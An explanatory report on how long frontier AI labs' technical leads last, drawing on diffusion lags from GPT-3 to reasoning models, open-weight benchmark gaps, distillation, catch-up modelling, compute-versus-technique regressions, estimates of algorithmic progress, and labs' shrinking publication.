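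Rivals would learn from a product built on the combination that there was something to find, and they already have all the parts. DeepSeek needed only a few months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose method OpenAI had not published. How long the lead lasts probably depends most on how unusual the combination is. Several labs will try a combination of two popular topics at about the same time, but the lead might last for years if the combination joins a current method with a forgotten paper from the 1980s.

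Nobody can tell from the literature whether a lab has already found a useful connection between published results and kept it private. Swanson and Smalheiser said they could show only that a connection was missing from print, since somebody might have noticed it and not published it. A lab using such a connection today would leave no trace in the public record unless it published the result or an outside group found the same connection.

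## How long leads in AI have lasted

A lab can hide a technique but usually sells the models built with it, so the time rivals take to release comparable models gives some idea of how long the lab's lead lasted. Since 2020, rivals have taken from about two months to almost two years to catch up with a leading language model. Much of that range comes from different definitions of catching up.

### What a lag measures

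A rival has matched an ability when its model does as well on the same tests, whatever methods it used. It has replicated a method when it trains a new model in the same way and gets the same result. An open equivalent exists only when the public can download a model that good.

These events can happen more than a year apart. The strongest labs have little reason to repeat a rival's work when they could spend the compute on something better, so a match often comes before a replication. An open equivalent also needs a company that can build the model and wants to give it away. The lag can also depend on which release date is used for a model. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measuring to the release of the weights instead of the first sale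 would add up to 12 days to the lag.

None of these dates shows when the technique spread. A rival may have understood it months before its own model was ready, or matched the result without ever learning the technique.

The length of a lead also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader passed the follower's level three months ago, the backward-looking gap is three months. But if the follower improves half as fast as the leader did, the forward-looking gap is six months. Most published lags are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

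### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study of nine language models, including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months, in May 2022. It was the first comparable model whose weights outsiders could get, although Meta had to approve each request. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

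DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. It held back its own paper by about nine months, until December 2021, so anyone who relied on publication dates would have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months sooner, and counted from that earlier date, DeepMind took eleven months. He thinks both labs delayed partly because they wanted to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

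He distinguishes four ways a model or technique can spread. In open publication, its developers release it or allow someone else to. In replication, another group trains a model with the same architecture from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance. In incremental research, a fairly small change to an existing method produces something as good or better. In multiple discovery, more than one group finds the same thing independently. He left out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have played a part, though a successful theft might go undetected.

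Models like GPT-3 spread at first mostly through incremental research. By Cottier's count, developers built nine this way before OPT-175B, without making the weights of any of them widely available. A lab that can afford to copy GPT-3 can usually afford to try to beat it, which helps explain why a model better than GPT-3 came 16 months before a copy of it.

Cottier attributes the 23-month gap mainly to the cost of compute and, after that, to a shortage of people who had trained models of that size. He puts the total compute cost of GPT-3, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, at about $49 million, compared with $6 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips account for part of the difference. Secrecy about the method explains little of the gap, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture, details of its training and its main settings.

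EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 but finished only a much smaller model. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's published settings saved the group a month of work, while the lack of public training code added two months.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. Cottier concludes that they didn't appreciate how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Their main problem was underestimating the technique rather than not knowing it. Baidu's researchers had published a description of much of this predictable improvement in 2017, so part of what DeepMind and Google missed was already public.

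Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its paper on scaling laws, another group would have discovered one or the other about six months later. His 90% range is one to 18 months. These figures are his judgement, but they are one of the few estimates of how long a particular AI secret would have lasted.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI disclosed much less about its next big advance. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a powerful discovery, which some staff connected with a project called Q*. The system could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems, but Reuters did not explain how it worked.

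On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Press reports had already linked this line of work to Q*. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that accuracy rose with more training and when the model spent longer on an answer. It withheld the training method and hid the model's raw intermediate steps from users.

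The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. That was 130 days after o1-preview, the lag given by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. DeepSeek also published its recipe, whose central step is short:

1. Take a trained language model and give it problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems.
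2. Have it write a group of answers to each problem, and score each answer.
3. From each score, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights to make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

Suppose one answer out of four is right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An early version that used only this kind of training improved from 15.6% to 71% of problems solved on the first attempt in an American school mathematics contest. R1 itself needed more steps, including a small set of readable worked examples at the start.

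DeepSeek had published the scoring method GRPO in February 2024, so it had a central part of its recipe seven months before OpenAI released anything it could imitate.

### What outsiders learned from knowing it was possible

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a possible "four minute mile" effect. Once one lab makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put much more effort into it. For example, several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. The essay also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

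Outsiders knew that o1 involved reinforcement learning and that longer reasoning helped, and they could test the model themselves. But they still had to find a method. Many guessed that OpenAI scored each step of the reasoning separately, or searched through a tree of possible steps as Go programs do. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both approaches without success. Knowing that the problem had a solution gave outsiders reason to look for a method, but didn't rule out many wrong guesses.

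The earlier rumour seems to have helped rivals much less. Almost ten months passed between the Reuters report and o1-preview, and no rival released a comparable model in that time. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think. Some rivals may have been close already, which makes it hard to tell how much o1 sped them up.

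It is also unclear when OpenAI's lead began and ended. If the company already had the essential method in November 2023, it was about 14 months ahead of DeepSeek instead of four, but nobody outside OpenAI has established that it did. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, DeepSeek's R1 was still 12 points short of OpenAI's model, and an updated version closed the gap only in May 2025, so by that measure DeepSeek took eight and a half months to catch up.

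The interval was similar in 2025. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, so neither had a meaningful lead over the other. On 27 November, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that also solved five of the six. DeepSeek explained in its paper how it had trained one model to grade proofs and used the grades to train another to write them.

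The open equivalent came 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost exactly the same interval as for R1. The comparison is less demanding than it appears, because solutions to the 2025 problems had been public for four months when DeepSeek released its model. DeepSeek was also the follower in both cases, and answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check.

### Open-weight models in 2026

For each of many open-weight models, Raschka counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high on a general index of ability to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was 71 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

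On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, or about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. An average is less sensitive to the date, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026 on its own index.

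The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for an earlier group of open models. The lower figure came from narrow tasks and the higher one from longer simulated attacks.

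*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers can practise for them. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues say that K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

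| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general index | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, same index | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January, general index | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
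| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

Mixing these measures can make a lead seem to disappear. In May, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios cites this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Amodei was talking about cybersecurity, and the later estimates by AISI and Barry in that area overlap with the lower end of his range.

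The evidence that lags are getting shorter is mixed. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era. Open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, the benchmark for the first era, until July 2024. They took eight and a half months to match o1 in the second era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the third. However, they took six months to match GPT-5.2, another closed model from the start of the third era. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, especially when the same people choose the tests and starting points for each.

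*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because each company released more models. But these gaps are in rating points, and a small gap can still take months to close. Voters may also find it harder to tell two models apart when both answer most questions well.

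Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimated lag for open models of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. On these figures, the lag has stayed at a few months for nearly two years, with no clear downward trend.

### Why unreleased models matter

All of these lags are measured from when a closed model goes on sale, which can be long after its developer finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues put that delay at 218 days for GPT-4. They estimate 114 days for Anthropic's Fable, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026.

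Followers have unreleased models too, so the whole of the leader's delay cannot simply be added to the lag. If the leader waits w₁ days between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits w₂ days, the real lag between the two finished models is

observed lag + w₁ − w₂.

For example, if the leader releases its models 114 days after finishing them and a follower waits only 30 days, a follower that is 93 days behind on release dates is really 177 days behind. The difference in waiting times hides 84 days of the lead, almost as many as the release dates show. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

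Some customers may get access to a model before the public does. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of trusted security teams access to Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. In late September Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, but must have had the model for longer. Anthropic and OpenAI also used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, and those models did not appear on any public index.

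A lab could also have a technique it has not yet used in any finished model. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever", but their cases are methods that labs put into products. Release dates cannot show how long a lab has kept a technique secret if it never sold that technique in any form.

### Copying answers without learning the technique

A follower can narrow the gap by sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers, a practice called distillation. The follower learns what good answers look like, but not how the leader got its model to produce them.

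DeepSeek trained smaller models on worked solutions from R1, which had gained its ability through reinforcement learning. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. The smaller models got much of R1's ability by imitation. A company that used R1's answers in the same way would not have needed to know how DeepSeek trained R1, or even that it used reinforcement learning.

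Epoch AI guesses that training on a leader's answers may let a follower get several times more from the same compute. About four billion tokens of R1's output are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But copying probably doesn't fully explain how followers catch up, because a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and the follower still has to build the tools for that.

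Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude in this way. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came mainly from original changes to its architecture. It adds that Moonshot improved the model again with K3.1 Pro after American labs had strengthened their defences against copying. Both points count against the claim that Chinese models owe everything to copying, but neither rules out that copying helped. A model with an original architecture can still be trained on another model's answers, and a company may have collected those answers before the defences were strengthened.

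A short lag is weak evidence that a technique has leaked, because a leader could keep its method completely secret and still lose most of its lead by selling the results.

### A simple model of catching up

How much of a follower's progress comes from the leader, and how much from its own research? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper on international agreements to pause AI development, uses a model in which a follower moves at the speed

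a + δG.

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in ability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead, because there is a lot to learn, and slows as the gap closes.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, so after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The gap reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

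If the follower had kept pace until the leader halted, the leader's head start was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The catch-up time divided by the head start is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, so the two times determine u. If a six-month lead took 12 months to close, for example, the ratio is two and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplied u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's speed at the halt.

Suppose the leader and the follower have both been gaining one point a month, and the leader stops six points ahead. The follower gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and, at first, 0.8 from diffusion. When the gap has halved to three points, it gains only 0.4 a month from diffusion, so its total speed has dropped to 0.6. Because of this slowdown, the follower needs 12 months to gain the six points that took the leader six months.

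The result is sensitive to the length of the lead. Gan uses leads of four to eight months, with the catch-up time fixed at 12 months. The last column of the table adds how long the follower would need to catch up if diffusion stopped completely at the halt (G₀/a).

| Lead at the halt | u | Share of speed from diffusion | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
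| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 29 months |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

The catch-up time matters just as much. If a follower six months behind caught up in only seven months, about 27% of its speed would come from diffusion.

Gan's calibration uses a more complicated version, in which the follower's research speeds up as compute grows and AI helps with more of the work. In that version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. The simple formula gives a similar figure, 80%, but the match doesn't confirm it, because Gan fitted the calibration to the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up. Both of those targets are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan states that the 81% is implied by the model and that nobody has measured it directly.

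Catch-up time is hard to estimate from historical data. The lags in Raschka's data show how far followers were behind leaders that kept advancing, but measuring catch-up time requires a leader that stopped advancing. The calibration also assumes that the follower has much less compute than the leader. With equal compute, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months.

If its assumptions are roughly right, the model can still show how much secrecy might extend a lead. If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, so halving diffusion would eventually double the lead. In the six-month example, the lead would grow to a little over nine months after a year and approach 12 months in the long run. If the leader stopped diffusion altogether, it would be more than 15 months ahead after a year, and its lead would keep growing.

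But δ covers every way knowledge spreads from the leader, including published papers, staff changing jobs, copied answers and stolen code. A leader that stopped publishing would cut off only the first. The model also treats every part of the gap as equally easy to close. In the six-month example, diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month, as if any secret would last seven or eight months on average. A single technique that outsiders could neither infer nor steal would not spread at that rate.

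## How much of a lead comes from unpublished techniques

A lab that is several months ahead may know techniques its rivals don't, or it may just have more chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two explanations with data on 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They found that some companies get much more out of their compute than others, but at the frontier they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

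### Splitting up a test score

Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with scores corrected for guessing. They calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + period + developer + residual.

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and c is its compute. The period term captures progress that the whole field shared, and the developer term captures a company's average advantage over small developers at the same compute. The residual contains anything specific to one model.

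They estimate β at 0.79, so an effect of size d has the same effect on scores as multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79). The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024. Shared progress between those periods was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations in late 2024 would do as well as one trained with 7.5 × 10²⁴ in early 2023. If compute stayed the same, a score of 30% would rise to about 46%.

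| Difference | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| Actual compute, best model of the last period against best of the first | 5,000 |
| Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek against small developers | 2.3 |
| OpenAI against small developers | 10 |
| Microsoft against small developers | 60 |
| Models from the same developer, 90th against 10th percentile | 41 |

The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, the left-hand side of the equation. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The residual subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute and developer would predict. OpenAI's advantage over Meta in technique was therefore equivalent to only about a doubling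 of compute, while the compute used increased 5,000-fold.

Across all 809 models, compute explains much less of the variation in scores, about 32%. Company effects explain 14–18%, depending on whether the sample includes small developers. Almost half the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models.

The 80–90% figure describes how the best models reached their scores, but a lead is a gap between two labs at one moment. Two labs that train with similar amounts of compute can still be months apart, and then compute explains almost none of the gap. On the study's central estimates, OpenAI got about 4.6 times as much from its compute as DeepSeek did, which is equivalent to roughly a year and a half of progress if the compute needed for a given score halves every eight months. The study gives strong evidence that techniques differ between companies, but its estimates for OpenAI,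 Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the companies that matter most here, are too imprecise to distinguish reliably from zero.

### What the secret sauce contains

The largest company effects belong to Microsoft and Nvidia. Neither had the best model in either period, but both had small models that did unusually well for their size. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on the test was one of Google's. Nvidia later passed that score with a model that used a fiftieth of the compute, and company effects account for about half of that reduction.

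Mertens and colleagues count high-quality data and teacher models, the larger models used in distillation, as part of the secret sauce. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Some of the 60-fold advantage may therefore come from uncounted compute, and a rival who learned the method would still need a good teacher.

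An error in the other direction is also likely. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han argue that much research on model design is valuable mainly because it makes larger amounts of compute usable. Very large runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and a lab that doesn't know how to prevent this can't use all its chips. The regression attributes the results of this know-how to compute, even when the know-how is secret.

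Sudden techniques are especially hard to detect in this kind of data. Suppose a company finds a technique worth a tenfold gain and uses it in a third of its models. The company's average advantage rises only 2.2-fold, since 10^(1/3) is about 2.2. The other 4.6-fold goes into the residuals of those models, where it looks the same as careful fine-tuning or a lucky run. Mertens and colleagues say that the residual includes innovations a company made partway through the period, and that they had too few models to estimate how company effects changed. Most of the 41-fold spread within companies probably has ordinary causes, such as specialisation, but it is wide enough that several important secret techniques could also contribute to it.

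The estimate of shared progress is also uncertain. The whole 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. Among major developers alone, the gain was about 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Part of the apparent shared progress may have been smaller developers adopting what the leaders already knew.

The compute figures for 16 proprietary models, including important frontier ones, come from outside estimates. Without these models, the best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, and the contribution of compute to the frontier's rise falls from 2.9 to 1.5, although it is still the largest contribution. The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data do not cover the compute used during reasoning. Adding them makes frontier progress depend less on scale, but scale is still the biggest factor.

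### Techniques that are worth more to large labs

The equation assumes that a technique multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount, but Gundlach and colleagues found gains that depend on scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

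They then extended these curves to about 10²² operations, the compute of typical notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. "Chinchilla scaling", a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, gave another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the combined gain would be about 20-fold, so the same knowledge gives the larger developer a gain nearly 170 times as large.

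These large numbers depend on extending the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude. A small error in its slope would change them a lot, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from different improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicts a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. A lab with many small unpublished techniques may therefore have a smaller lead than their separate gains would suggest.

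Even a very good secret technique may not be enough for a small group to catch up with a large lab. Suppose the lab trains with 10²⁶ operations and the group with 10²². A technique worth a tenfold gain at any scale lets the group match a model trained with 10²³ operations by ordinary methods, still a thousandth of what the lab uses. The group would need a 10,000-fold gain to match the lab. If the lab had the tenfold technique, it could train a model that would otherwise take 10²⁷ operations, which perhaps nobody else can afford.

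*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better techniques. The access effect gives more groups access to existing abilities, and the performance effect lets the biggest spenders reach new ones first. If an important ability appears only above some threshold of performance, a large lab may be the only one with it until techniques or chips improve further. The paper at first assumes that everyone shares the gains equally, then notes that frontier developers increasingly keep them to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023.

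Small tests can exaggerate or hide a technique's value at scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small group can't easily tell these from techniques that keep working at large scale. It could overtake a large lab only with a technique that made most of the lab's compute unnecessary, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

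How much the remaining gap matters depends on what the model is used for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100, developers with fixed budgets eventually catch up with those whose spending keeps growing, provided both benefit from the same progress in chips and techniques. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap can persist or grow. By one standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute, so a technique equivalent to ten times the compute would cut errors by only about 30%. That reduction would hardly show on a test where most models already score near the maximum, but it could matter a great deal in a long project where one mistake ruins the result.

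### Is required compute still halving every eight months?

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. The shared gain that Mertens and colleagues found equals a halving about every seven months, but other recent estimates vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three- to 60-fold.

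The lowest estimates come from experiments that hold the most factors constant. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold saving and better designs a 3.7-fold saving. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

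The highest estimates come from measuring how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones on tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year by its main method. MIRI got 60-fold from a weighted average of several trends, although its central guess for the coming year is lower. These figures include gains from better data and some training on other models' answers, and may also include gains from practice for the tests. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training was tenfold, with an 80% range of two- to 50-fold.

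The last column of the table shows how long ordinary progress would take to produce a tenfold gain at each rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public designs and data, small models | 1.57× | 5 years |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, at growing scale | 2.1× | 3 years |
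| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Matching earlier test results | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI | Matching earlier test results | 60× | 7 months |

Eight months is still a reasonable middle figure, but it combines processes that run at very different speeds. Rivals might need years to make up for a secret technique that gave a tenfold improvement if they could rely only on published designs and data, but months if they could also train on the answers of the leader's model.

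A more basic problem with using these rates to judge secrets is that the eight-month estimate assumes every lab has equally good techniques at any given time, which rules out secret techniques from the start. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on the estimate, acknowledges this assumption. Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

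Some of the measured progress may also require no new ideas. If a lab adopts the transformer and then only trains larger models, its measured advantage over LSTMs keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern models could appear to improve by 63% a year against LSTMs while gaining nothing against ordinary transformers.

### Has any technique been large enough?

In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei said that frontier companies regularly discover small gains equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes medium ones of about two times, and "every once in a while very large ones" of about ten times. At the eight-month doubling rate, these are worth two, eight and 27 months of progress. Most single secrets are evidently too small to be decisive, but a few might be large enough.

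A tenfold gain would be more dangerous if the lab that already had the most compute found it, particularly if the technique looked unimpressive in small tests and the lab didn't sell the results. The figures also can't rule out a technique that does something older methods couldn't do at any scale, because its advantage couldn't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

Reasoning training is the best recent example of a sudden gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute in its main training to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, and the reasoning stage probably added less than 20% to the training compute. For a similar pair of Anthropic models, the estimates ranged from one to 100 times, with about ten in the middle, and roughly half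 of that gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answered. There was essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the tests.

The technique was also cheap at first. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was "enough to get huge gains", according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to show how far compute explains the performance of frontier models, so a change in technique weakened that pattern within months of the end of their data.

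OpenAI kept the training method behind o1-preview secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months after that model's release. The method was inexpensive to use, which helps followers as much as leaders. The technique was sudden if the standard is a tenfold gain, but it did not give OpenAI a decisive lead.

The transformer might have given Google a large lead if Google had kept it secret. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as compute-efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute levels, and this advantage would have grown as Google trained larger models. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a rival would have needed almost three years to make up even the initial gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a much lower estimate, equal to nearly two years of the field's progress. Either lead would have been large for a company that also had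 some of the most computing power in the world. But few people in 2017 knew how valuable the design would be at scale, and Google published it.

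## How well technical secrets have been kept

Google published the transformer in 2017, but a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, told the Financial Times in 2025, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) repeats this remark and the newspaper's report that DeepMind delays "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Open-weight models are usually three or four months behind the best closed ones on general tests, so a technique may no longer give Google much of an advantage by the time a six-month embargo ends.

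### What frontier labs stopped publishing

OpenAI had gone further two years earlier. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results but left out the model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. By February 2024 the top AI companies were asking staff to keep results secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

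Some companies have been secretive from the start. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised about $3 billion within a year without releasing a product or describing its method. When asked in a November 2025 interview how AI might learn as reliably as people do, Sutskever said he had opinions about it, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a decisive technique, a promising idea or neither.

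According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over the publications of outside groups that test their models, because they were worried about trade secrets.

How much labs have withheld is harder to measure, since nobody can count unpublished papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Google DeepMind had 969, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62, so the public literature loses far more when DeepMind tightens its rules than when OpenAI does. The paper found some evidence that publication declined generally between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. This was before the Financial Times reported the new rules,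 and part of the decline may have come from DeepMind's shift from pure research to building Google's Gemini models.

Companies' share of the literature has also shrunk. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the proportion of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that at five AI conferences, the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. The number of industry papers may not have fallen, because the conferences grew so fast. Recent industry papers document their code and data better than earlier ones did, possibly because companies now publish mainly what no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, published papers don't reliably show what the labs are working on.

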